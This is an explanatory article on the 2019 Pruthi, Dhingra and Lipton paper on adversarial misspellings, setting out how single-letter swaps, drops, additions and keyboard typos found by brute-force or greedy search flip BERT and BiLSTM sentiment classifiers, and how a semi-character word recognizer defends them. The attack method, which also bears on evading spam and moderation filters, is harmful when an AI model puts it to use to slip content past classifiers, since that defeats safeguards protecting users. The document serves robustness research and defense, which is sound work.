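# Robust word recognition against adversarial misspellings: the 2019 paper by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton

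## Misspelling as an attack on text classifiers

An adversarial misspelling is a typo chosen to make a language-processing program give the wrong answer while leaving the text readable to people. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example from a film review: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment classifier labels this line positive. Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" changes the label to negative, as does leaving the "o" out of "downbeat".

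Danish Pruthi, Bhuwan Dhingra and Zachary Lipton wrote the paper at Carnegie Mellon University, and it appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Lipton directs the university's Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence lab, according to its page *Zachary Lipton*.

Misspelling was a practical problem long before anyone studied it with neural networks. Spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the words readable to the recipient, and people living under keyword censorship do the same to talk to each other. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) also mentions hate speech that evades automatic moderation. By contrast, researchers have published many attacks on image recognition, but Pruthi and colleagues observe that few people encounter one outside a laboratory.

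### What the classifier receives

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. Alterations to an image can be too faint to notice, but a reader can always see alterations to text, so the test is whether the reader still understands the sentence.

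Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton attack two kinds of classifier. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) processes a sentence word by word, once in each direction, and keeps a running memory of the words it has processed. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a larger language model that learns general patterns from a large amount of text. A user then trains it further on a particular task.

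How a typo affects these models depends on how they encode words. A word-only model replaces each word in a fixed vocabulary with a list of numbers specific to that word. It replaces any string outside the vocabulary with a single shared token, UNK, for "unknown". A character-only model builds its representation of a word from the letters, so it can represent any string. A word-plus-character model joins the two representations. BERT has a fixed list of common words and fragments, called word-pieces, and splits any word not on the list into fragments that are.

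For a word-only model, a typo in "beautiful" amounts to deleting the word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) exploited this in an attack called DeepWordBug, described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. They first found the words that mattered most to the classifier's decision, partly by replacing each word with the unknown token and measuring how the score changed, and then misspelled those words. The kind of typo made little difference, because nearly all the misspellings became the same unknown token.

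### The permitted edits

Pruthi and colleagues allow the attacker four kinds of edit, each to a single word. The counts in the last column are for the word "beautiful".

| Edit | What it does | Example | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two adjacent inner letters | beuatiful | 6 |
| Drop | removes an inner letter | beutiful | 7 |
| Add | inserts a letter inside the word | beauxtiful | up to 208 |
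| Key | replaces an inner letter with a neighbor on the QWERTY keyboard | beaytiful | about 30 |

The first and last letters always stay in place. The attacker may not edit words of fewer than four letters, or stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "because" that carry grammar more than content. (The Pruthi and colleagues code takes its stopwords from NLTK, a widely used toolkit for processing language.)

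"Beautiful" has seven inner letters, so an attacker can drop any of the seven or swap any of six adjacent pairs. There are eight gaps between the "b" and the final "l", and each can take any of 26 letters, which makes 208 insertions. Seven of those are duplicates, because doubling an inner letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after it, and that leaves 201. The number of keyboard edits depends on which keys one counts as neighbors. Altogether, the attacker has roughly 240 ways to misspell this one word.

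None of those strings is a current English word. Unless one of them entered the vocabulary through a typo in the training data, a word-only model turns all 240 into UNK, so the attacker can only erase the word. A character-only model receives 240 different inputs, and so does a word-piece model, because each string breaks into a different sequence of fragments. Against either of these models, the attacker can try all 240 and keep the one that does the most harm.

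Pruthi and colleagues found that models that look inside words were more fragile than the word-only model when an attacker picked the most damaging of 240 typos, though they may cope better with random typos, which leave most of the letters in place. A single edit per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *HotFlip* how such a model can fail. They changed one letter of a word and looked up which words the model's internal representation now most resembled. When "local" became "loral", the closest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the five nearest. The character model had confused the misspelling with other words, where a word-only model would have registered an unknown word.

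Some edits produce a real word. Swapping the middle letters of "salt" gives "slat", and dropping the "l" from "place" gives "pace". This is rare for longer words. Gao and colleagues point out that seven letters can form about eight billion strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues allow such edits, but Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded any change that produced a word in the vocabulary because they considered it more likely to alter the meaning.

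### What readers can put up with

The limits on the attacker come from research on reading. For his 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Graham Rawlinson ran about 36 experiments, by his own rough count, on scrambled and replaced letters. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely independently of their position, while beginnings and endings matter as units.

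A distorted version of this finding spread online in September 2003, in a message claiming that, according to a researcher at "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", only the first and last letters of a word need to be in the right place. Matt Davis, who works on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, analyzed the message line by line. As a counterexample, he gave a news sentence scrambled by the same rule, in which "manslaughter" became "magltheuansr", which few people can read easily. He argued that the message's author had, perhaps unknowingly, made it legible: short words and function words stayed intact and preserved the grammar, most letters moved only a place or so, and no scrambled word spelled another word. The attack rules meet many of these conditions, since they leave stopwords and short words unchanged and swap only adjacent letters, but they still allow a swap to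 produce another real word, as when "salt" becomes "slat".

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) measured how much transposed letters hinder reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. About 40% of the words had letters transposed, in one of three places.

| Letters transposed | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
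|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| inner | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| end | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms |

A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, and more and longer fixations indicate harder reading. Swapping letters inside a word slowed the students by 11%, compared with 26% for swaps at the end of a word and 36% for swaps at the beginning. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues reprinted the eye-movement figures in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016) and designed a spelling model around them. Pruthi and colleagues later used that model as the starting point for their defense.

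These results support the swap edit well, but their support for the other edits is uneven. Sakaguchi and colleagues summarize a different kind of evidence for drops and additions: people recognize BLACK or JUSTICE faster after an experimenter flashes "blck" or "juastice" too briefly for them to notice. The keyboard edit has the weakest support because it replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key, which need not look similar, and replacing letters is far more disruptive than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner letters and tripled when the replacements looked different.

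But those experiments damaged text much more heavily than this attack, in which Pruthi and colleagues change one or two letters in a whole sentence. They also checked 50 reviews that the classifier got wrong because of a typo and 50 untouched ones. The sentiment was still plain in 48 of the first group and 49 of the second. That sample is small, but Ebrahimi and colleagues got a similar result with 600 news items, half of them altered. The median accuracy of crowd workers fell by less than two percentage points. Typos of this kind therefore seem to preserve the meaning in nearly every case. Later researchers disputed whether real attackers would keep to the same rules.

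### Robustness and the search for the worst typo

Pruthi and colleagues score a classifier under attack by its robustness, which is easiest to write in two steps. Each sentence first gets a score $m(s)$ for the worst that a typo can do to it:

$$m(s) = \min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]$$

The robustness of the classifier $C$ against the attacker $A$ is then the average of these scores:

$$R_{C,A} = \mathbb{E}_s[m(s)]$$

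Here $s$ is a sentence, $y$ is its true label, and $A(s)$ is the set of altered versions that the attacker may produce. $C(s')$ is the label that the classifier gives to an altered version $s'$, and $\mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]$ is 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is taken over all the altered versions, so a sentence scores 0 if even one permitted typo makes the classifier mislabel it. $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over sentences. $R$ is therefore the classifier's accuracy under attack, the share of sentences that it labels correctly whichever permitted typo the attacker tries.

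$R$ is a worst-case measure. A spammer who can test only a few messages against a filter will often miss the one typo that works, so a classifier with a low $R$ may do better in practice than $R$ indicates. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton preferred the worst case because faster methods of finding harmful typos still search for the same minimum. If $R$ goes up, every such method has less to find. This holds only for attacks within the permitted set. HotFlip, for instance, can make edits outside it, such as changing the first letter of a word or putting an exclamation mark in the middle.

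Brute force can find the minimum when only one edit is allowed. The attacker tries every permitted edit of every eligible word and stops as soon as the label flips. A review with ten words as long as "beautiful" has about 2,400 such edits, which a computer can try quickly. If the attacker edits two different words, the same review has about 2.6 million combinations, and with longer texts or more edits the number soon becomes too large to search.

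For two edits, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton search greedily. They keep the single edit that left the classifier least confident of the right answer, then try every permitted edit on the remaining words. In the ten-word review, this takes about 4,600 attempts in all. The search can miss successful attacks, because two typos that do little harm separately may flip the label together, and the search never tries that pair if neither typo was the most damaging on its own. Some sentences that pass the test would therefore fail a full search, so the two-edit score is an upper bound on true robustness.

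Researchers can run the attack using TextAttack, a software library that collects published attacks on language models. Its "Pruthi2019" recipe uses the same four edits, the same protected words and letters, and greedy search. The recipe changes one word by default and never edits a word twice, so its limit on words also limits the number of character edits.

### Earlier attacks on language models

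By 2019 several groups had shown that small changes to text could make language models fail, though in different ways. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph and tested models on questions about the paragraph. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The added sentence shared words with the question but did not answer it, and the models failed to distinguish it from a sentence that did. Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability. Typos exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, in which a model's output changes although the meaning of the text stays the same. Jia and Liang also defined "adversarial accuracy", the average score on examples that an adversary has altered, which is closely related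 to the robustness formula.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, put random typos in nearly every word instead of choosing one or two words to misspell. Swapping two inner letters in each word of four or more letters cut a German-to-English system's score from 34.8 to 9.3 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. As one remedy, they represented each word by the average of its letters, so that letter order no longer mattered. This protected the French model against scrambled text, where it scored 34.3, but did almost nothing against keyboard typos, where it scored 4.3. On naturally occurring errors, Google's spell-checker recovered part of the loss in French and German but none in Czech.

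HotFlip was chiefly a faster way to find damaging edits. A brute-force attacker has to run the classifier once for every candidate edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model, who can compute its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to each part of the input. One gradient computation estimates the effect of every possible letter change. This speed also made it practical to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training. It lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 69%, which Ebrahimi and colleagues still considered too high.

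Defenses had mostly been an afterthought to attacks. *TextBugger* (2018) presented another attack, along with a self-described preliminary exploration of two defenses, a commercial spell-checker and adversarial training. With the spell-checker in place, 35.6% of the attacks on Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, still succeeded. The paper added that an attacker could get around adversarial training by changing the attack's parameters often. Pruthi and colleagues used a deliberately simple attack and put most of their effort into the defense. They left the classifier unchanged and placed a second model in front of it to predict which words the writer had meant.

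## How the word recognizer defends a classifier

Pruthi and colleagues call the recognizer $W$ and the downstream classifier $C$. $W$ takes a sentence $s$ and outputs one word for each input word, and $C$ labels the result. The system's label for $s$ is therefore $C(W(s))$.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton train the word recognizer separately from the classifier. The recognizer learns nothing about sentiment, so in principle the same one can correct the input to a sentiment classifier, a spam filter or any other model that takes text. Training a sentiment classifier requires someone to mark each review as positive or negative, but the recognizer can be trained on any correctly spelled text without hand labeling, because a program can add the typos and use the original words as the right answers.

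The recognizer was meant to be reusable across tasks, but this was largely untested. For a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton retrained it on that task's text. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues describe the typo corrector as a defense that is trained once and then reused, but in their comparison they too trained one on each task's data.

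### From letters to a word

The recognizer is adapted from the semi-character recurrent neural network, or ScRNN, of Sakaguchi and colleagues. The network is called "semi-character" because it receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and the letters between them in no particular order.

The vocabulary in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues uses 66 different characters. Each word becomes three lists of 66 numbers, which together make a vector of 198 numbers. The list for the first letter has a 1 in that letter's slot and 0 everywhere else, and the list for the last letter works the same way. The middle list counts how often each character occurs inside the word. For "beautiful" and four of its misspellings, the entries other than zero are these:

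| Word as typed | First | Inner letters, with counts | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beutiful (drop) | b | e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beauxtiful (add) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2, x 1 | l |
| beaytiful (key) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 1, y 1 | l |

"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same vector, so swapping inner letters cannot change the recognizer's prediction, however well it was trained. The same holds for all 2,520 arrangements of the word's seven inner letters.

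The other edits change the vector, but the encoding still leaves the attacker fewer choices. An added "x" changes the counts in the same way wherever it is inserted, so the 208 possible insertions into "beautiful" produce only 26 different vectors. Across all four kinds of edit, the word's roughly 240 misspellings produce about 60 vectors.

A BiLSTM then processes the vectors of the whole sentence in both directions. At each position $i$ it produces a list of numbers $h_i$ that combines the word's own vector with its context on either side. A final layer converts $h_i$ into a probability for each word $v$ in the vocabulary:

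$$P(v \mid s, i) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_i)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_i)}$$

Here $w_v$ is a list of numbers the network has learned for the word $v$, and the product $w_v \cdot h_i$ is large when $v$ fits the letters and the context. The sum runs over all words $u$ in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add to 1. The recognizer outputs the most probable word.

The original network of Sakaguchi and colleagues ran from left to right only, and its $h_i$ had 650 numbers. They also tried smaller versions, and with 50 numbers the network still recovered 98.5% of scrambled words, compared with 99.0% at full size. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton used 50.

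To train the recognizer, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton apply one of the four edits to each word of a film review and have the network predict the original words. Because every word is edited, the training text is much more heavily damaged than a sentence under attack. The penalty at each position is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives the correct word. It is close to zero when $P$ is near 1 and grows as $P$ falls.

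Pruthi and colleagues give an example on their code page, where the trained recognizer turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The misspelling "witsesed" is missing an "n" and has two letters out of order, which takes more than one edit. But the encoding ignores order, so the recognizer receives the same vector as it would for "witessed", which has only one dropped letter.

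### Words that collide

"Form" and "from" have identical vectors because they have the same first, last and inner letters, and the vectors ignore the order of the inner letters. The recognizer has to choose between them from the context even when the writer has spelled the word correctly, so the defense can introduce an error into a sentence that nobody has attacked.

Context usually shows which word is right. "I am originally ___ New York" needs "from", and "I have just signed the ___" needs "form". In the New York sentence, the most useful words come after the gap, which is a reason to run the network in both directions. Sakaguchi and colleagues list some errors their left-to-right version made, including "from" where the right word was "form", "three" for "there" and "trial" for "trail". Apart from capitalization mistakes, most of its errors were of this kind.

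Sakaguchi and colleagues varied how many earlier words the network took into account during training, and it made almost no difference. Accuracy on scrambled words was 98.7% with the current word alone and 99.0% with the two words before it as well. They suggested that context is rarely needed to tell words apart, because few words share a vector.

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how few words become indistinguishable when their inner letters are scrambled. ("Typoglycemia" is a popular name for the ability to read such words.) They took the 1,094,782 distinct words of the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English, and put the inner letters of each in alphabetical order. Only 1,372 words, about 0.12%, became identical to another word, merging into 681 shared forms.

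That percentage understates the problem because some of the colliding words are very common. They occur 1,828 times each on average and about 2.5 million times in total, or roughly one word in forty of running text.

Sperduti and Moreo then tested whether context could distinguish the colliding words. They hid each colliding word in about 2.55 million sentences and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. The correct word scored highest 96.6% of the time. Accuracy was 99.7% for "form" against "from", but only 39.1% for "spectre" against "sceptre", which is worse than chance. If one word in forty is ambiguous and a model gets 3.4% of those wrong, collisions cause errors in fewer than one word in a thousand.

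A recognizer under attack would probably do somewhat worse, because BERT is far larger than a BiLSTM with 50 numbers per position, and because Sperduti and Moreo left the surrounding words intact, whereas an attacker may have misspelled one of them. But the result indicates that a model loses little by ignoring the order of inner letters in English words, and that collisions are not the main weakness of this defense.

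### Rare words and the three backoffs

Rare words are a bigger problem. The recognizer can only output words from its vocabulary, which Pruthi and colleagues cap at 10,000. Their film reviews contain more than 16,000 different words, so over 6,000 of them have no output unit in the final layer and are labeled UNK in training. Another 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occur in the training reviews.

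The usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton object that Sakaguchi and colleagues attacked and scored only words inside the vocabulary. A recognizer could then get a perfect score by learning a handful of words and ignoring the rest, but an attacker would misspell one of the words it ignored.

Murali (2020), in *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks*, gives examples that fit this worry. He put an ScRNN with a 10,000-word vocabulary in front of a different classifier, and the system still got sentences containing "pdoium" and "pohtosynthesis" wrong. Both are inner swaps, which the encoding cancels out if the recognizer has the word in its vocabulary. Most likely, the vocabulary lacked "podium" and "photosynthesis", although the classifier may have failed on those sentences for some other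 reason.

The recognizer needs a rule for what to output when it predicts UNK. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton call this rule a backoff, and they try three. The recognizer might need a backoff if, for example, a review says "a lugubrious, overlong drama", the attacker drops a letter to make "lugubrous", and "lugubrious" is not among the 10,000 words.

With **pass-through**, the recognizer leaves the word as typed, and the classifier receives "a lugubrous, overlong drama". A word-only classifier turns "lugubrous" into its own UNK. A character model or BERT processes the misspelled string as it would without the defense. The advantage is that correctly spelled rare words, such as actors' names, reach the classifier unchanged. Pass-through is the default in the released code.

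The **neutral** backoff replaces the word with "a", so the classifier receives "a a, overlong drama". Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton chose "a" because it is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it should not push the label either way. The attacker can delete the word but cannot put anything harmful in its place. However, the recognizer also deletes "lugubrious" when the writer spells it correctly, and in the paraphrase task this rule damaged correctly spelled names.

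With the **background** backoff, a second ScRNN predicts the word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained it on 54,000 film reviews from IMDb, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. If it has learned "lugubrious", it may restore the sentence completely. It may also predict a wrong word with similar letters, such as "luxurious", which would turn a complaint into praise.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton use the small model for frequent words and the larger one only for the rest, because they found the larger model less accurate on its own than the two combined. The larger model has nearly eight times as many words to choose from, and word frequencies in its training text differ from those in the reviews under test.

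The three backoff rules apply only when the small model predicts UNK, so they can't correct its other errors. If it predicts "luxurious" for "lugubrous", for example, the backoff is never used.

### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues argue that word error rate alone is not enough to choose a backoff, because it is an average over typos and an attacker does not pick typos at random.

In a hypothetical test, two recognizers each process the same 200 misspellings of one word. Recognizer A corrects 190 and turns the other ten into ten different wrong words. Recognizer B corrects only 160 and turns the other 40 into "a". A's error rate is 5% and B's is 20%, so A is the better spell-checker. But an attacker can get ten different wrong inputs to the classifier through A and only one through B. If each wrong input has a 10% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds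 against A with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and against B with probability 10%.

Sensitivity measures how many options the recognizer leaves open. For a sentence $s$, let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be the $n$ misspelled versions that the attacker can produce with one type of edit. Then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\{V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\}}{n}\right]$$

where $\#$ counts the distinct items in the braces and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over sentences. $V$ converts the recognizer's output into the form in which the classifier receives it. For a word-only classifier, $V$ maps every unknown string to UNK, so two different strings may count as one input. For a character or word-piece model they count as two. To estimate $S$, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton pick one word at random in each sentence and try every permitted edit of the given type on it.

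An attacker might swap letters in "beautiful" in one sentence and in "lugubrious" in another. The recognizer has "beautiful" in its vocabulary and predicts it correctly, but it predicts UNK for "lugubrious". The attacker has six possible swaps for "beautiful" and seven for "lugubrious".

| Backoff and classifier | "beautiful" | "lugubrious" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through, character model | 1/6 | 7/7 | 58% |
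| Pass-through, word-only model | 1/6 | 1/7 | 15% |
| Neutral, either model | 1/6 | 1/7 | 15% |

The recognizer outputs "beautiful" for all six versions of that word, whichever backoff is in use. The seven versions of "lugubrious" share one vector, and the recognizer predicts UNK for each. Pass-through then gives the classifier the strings as typed, so a character model receives seven different inputs. Pass-through therefore loses the encoding's guaranteed protection against swaps, but only for words outside the recognizer's vocabulary. The neutral backoff replaces all seven versions with "a".

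With the background model, the number of different inputs an attacker can send to the classifier depends on how consistent the model's predictions are. The eight ways of dropping an internal letter from "lugubrious" give six different vectors. If the model predicts the same word for all six, the classifier receives only one input, but each additional word it predicts gives the attacker another input to try. A model with a large vocabulary can predict more words, which is one reason a lower error rate can go with a higher sensitivity.

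Low sensitivity alone does not make a recognizer useful. If a recognizer replaced every word with "a", misspellings could not change the classifier's input, but the classifier would have no information to work with. A defense needs both few distinct outputs and few errors, which are close to what Jones and colleagues later called stability and fidelity. Sensitivity also does not measure how much harm each variant does, so twenty harmless variants raise it more than one ruinous variant.

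Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton took the idea from research on images. Researchers there often assume that an attacker must change each pixel by less than a small amount $\epsilon$, written $\|x - x'\|_\infty < \epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ gives the attacker more altered images to choose from, and so a better chance of fooling the classifier. Some defenses reduce this choice by rounding pixel values. For example, rounding brightness values between 0 and 255 to the nearest multiple of 32 removes most changes of two or three units before the classifier receives the image.

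*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) studies defenses of this kind and offers the intuition that they work because they leave the attacker a smaller space to search. It mentions spelling correction as a possible counterpart for text and concedes that attackers can adapt to such defenses. A word-only classifier already does a kind of rounding, since it maps nearly every typo to UNK, but a character model needs the recognizer to do this.

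The formula's values are hard to compare across types of edit. The classifier always receives at least one input, so the fraction for a sentence can't fall below $1/n$, and $n$ varies greatly with the type of edit. For "beautiful", a perfect recognizer would score 1/6, or 16.7%, under swaps and 1/208, or 0.5%, under additions, though the attacker has no options left in either case. A score of 10% under additions looks better than 16.7% under swaps but corresponds to about 21 different inputs.

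Sensitivity is therefore useful for comparing two defenses under the same type of edit, but not for comparing types of edit. The neutral backoff scored 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for additions, although additions did far more damage to the classifiers. Word length also affects the score. A four-letter word such as "form" has only one inner swap, so it scores 100% under swaps even with a perfect recognizer. A fair comparison between defenses has to use the same words for both.

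## What the authors' experiments found

Pruthi and colleagues tested the recognizer first as a spelling corrector and then as a defense for classifiers under attack. Their 2019 results concern the classifiers of that time.

### Correcting misspelled words

The test text came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film reviews rated by people for how positive they are. For the first experiment, Pruthi and colleagues misspelled every word of four or more letters except stopwords, which damages a review far more than one adversarial typo does. They compared the recognizer with After the Deadline, a context-aware open-source spell checker and the best free one they had found. The table gives word error rates in percent. In the last column, each word received one of the four edits at random.

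| Corrector | Swap | Drop | Add | Key | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Recognizer, neutral | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Recognizer, background | 5.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Large background model alone | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

The paper's main word recognition result is a 32% relative reduction in error, from 10.2% with pass-through to 6.9% with the background model.

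Most of that gain comes from the background model's larger vocabulary, which includes many words that never occur in the training reviews. Since swaps cannot change the recognizer's predictions, its 8.5% error under swaps must come almost entirely from words outside the small model's vocabulary, plus a few collisions such as "form" and "from". Mixing in the other three edits raises the error only to 10.2%.

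The recognizer had an advantage over After the Deadline, a general-purpose spell checker, because it had trained on film reviews and on the same four kinds of edit used in the test. Even so, After the Deadline did best on keyboard typos.

### Sentiment classification under attack

In the second experiment, Pruthi and colleagues kept only the clearly positive or negative reviews and let the attacker make one or two edits in each. Without an attack, BERT labeled 90.3% of the reviews correctly, more than any of the BiLSTM classifiers. When the attacker could choose among all four kinds of edit, one edit lowered BERT's accuracy to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%.

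Accuracy under attack counts a review as correct only if the classifier withstands every typo the attacker tries. BERT's 24.6% can therefore be lower than the 50% of labels a coin toss would get right without meaning that BERT had learned the labels backwards. Suppose a classifier labels each altered version correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, and the attacker tries 100 versions. The classifier would label all 100 correctly with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Tossing a coin for each version would almost never get all 100 right.

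Changes in meaning explain little of the damage the typos did. In the human check, 48 of 50 attacked and misclassified reviews kept their sentiment. If 4% of all successful attacks changed the sentiment, those changes would account for about two of the 44.5 points of accuracy that BERT lost to a single edit. At 12%, they would account for about five. The check did not cover typos that get past a word recognizer. More of those may turn one real word into another, which is more likely to change the meaning.

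One swap reduced BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, one drop to 59.2%, one keyboard typo to 54.3% and one addition to 46.2%. The edits that give an attacker more choices did more harm. An attacker limited to additions did almost as much harm as one who could use all four kinds of edit.

The next table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker may use all four kinds of edit. The first number in each pair is for one edit and the second for two.

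| Defense | Word-only | Character-only | Word-plus-character | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 79.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| None | 58.6 / 40.2 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 35.6 | 45.8 / 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 41.0 / 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | not tested | 47.0 / 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 55.8 / 37.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 | 48.5 / 37.4 | 67.0 / 55.0 |
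| Pass-through | 63.2 / 52.4 | 51.6 / 39.8 | 61.5 / 56.5 | 68.0 / 58.5 |
| Background | 59.6 / 49.0 | 53.6 / 47.2 | 59.4 / 49.8 | 73.0 / 67.5 |
| Neutral | 63.2 / 54.0 | 55.2 / 48.4 | 61.5 / 55.5 | 75.0 / 68.0 |

With neutral backoff, BERT's accuracy against one edit was 75.0%, 29 points higher than without a defense. The character-only classifier gained almost 23 points. The word-only and word-plus-character classifiers gained only about five points, but they had lost less accuracy to the attack without a defense.

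### Why further training failed

Data augmentation and adversarial training both train the classifier on misspelled text and leave its input unchanged. For data augmentation, Pruthi and colleagues doubled BERT's training set by adding randomly misspelled reviews. For adversarial training, they looked for misspellings that fooled the current classifier, trained it further on a random selection of them, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on a separate set of reviews.

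Neither data augmentation nor adversarial training helped much. With data augmentation, BERT's accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 45.8% with no defense. Adversarial training raised accuracy by about one point against one edit but lowered it by four points against two edits. When the attacker could make only one kind of edit, adversarial training's largest gain against a single edit was for keyboard typos, where it raised accuracy from 54.3% to 60.1%.

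Pruthi and colleagues observed that both versions of BERT had a low error on their training data but failed against attacks on new words. Training a classifier to treat "beuatiful" as praise does not teach it anything about "lugubrous", and a training set can include only a tiny share of the possible misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo make the same objection to data augmentation in general. They also describe an experiment by Heigold and colleagues in which translation and grammatical tagging systems trained on one kind of artificial typo did noticeably worse on other kinds.

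The recognizer has to deal with new words too, but it gets more information from each training review. Its training data give the correct word for every misspelling, whereas a sentiment classifier gets one label for the whole review. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this is why the recognizer did better.

A flaw in the released code may have weakened the augmentation baseline. When mixing edit types for augmentation, the script for the BiLSTM classifiers lists the swap twice and omits the keyboard edit. If the BERT experiment used the same list, BERT never trained on keyboard typos in the mixed setting. That would not explain the whole failure, because augmentation also failed against additions alone, where BERT's accuracy was 43.6% with augmentation and 46.2% with no defense.

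### Did the attacker search against the whole system?

In the one-edit tests, the attacker searched for typos that would fool the classifier and its defense together. In the released script, every candidate typo passes through the recognizer or spell checker before it reaches the classifier, and the search continues until the combined system gives the wrong label or the permitted edits run out. The attacker could therefore exploit the recognizer's own errors. A defense can look misleadingly strong if it is tested only on typos chosen to fool the classifier alone.

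The two-edit search is less thorough. After the first round, the script keeps the recognizer's corrected version of the most damaging sentence and makes the second edit to that. A real attacker would send both typos at once, and the second might change how the recognizer corrects the first. The difference is probably small, since Sakaguchi and colleagues found that their version of the network hardly needed context, but it makes the two-edit scores for defended classifiers less certain.

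This script covers only the BiLSTM classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues still list the pre-trained BERT models as something to add on their code page, so readers must rely on the paper's description of the attack for BERT. All the searches also used only the four permitted edits, and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found the recognizer effective only under such restrictions.

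### What the backoffs changed

The results for swaps closely match what one would expect from the design. With neutral backoff, BERT scored 88.3% whether there were no swaps, one or two, because it received the same input each time. With pass-through, one swap lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5%, because the scrambled versions of rare words still reached BERT.

Additions were harder to defend against. One addition lowered BERT's accuracy with neutral backoff to 78.0%.

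The spell checker lowered accuracy in two cases, both with one edit. The word-only classifier's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 55.8%, and the word-plus-character classifier's fell from 56.6% to 48.5%. A likely reason is that a spell checker may turn different typos into different real words, whereas a word-only model would have turned nearly all of them into UNK. This explanation is a guess, because Pruthi and colleagues did not measure the spell checker's sensitivity.

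Neutral backoff lowered BERT's accuracy on clean reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. If a share $p$ of reviews comes from an attacker who always finds the worst single typo, overall accuracy is $90.3 - 44.5p$ without a defense and $88.3 - 13.3p$ with neutral backoff. The defense therefore causes more errors than it prevents when $p$ is below about 6%. By the same calculation, neutral backoff is more accurate than pass-through once attacks make up more than about 18% of reviews. Real attackers are usually weaker than this one, which would raise both thresholds.

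### Error rate and sensitivity

The background model made the fewest word recognition errors, but BERT was more accurate with neutral backoff when under attack. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the share of an attacker's typos that reach the classifier as different inputs. The figures below are percentages for all four kinds of edit combined.

| Backoff | Word error rate | Sensitivity, word-only classifier | Sensitivity, other classifiers |
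|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 30.3 |
| Background | 6.9 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

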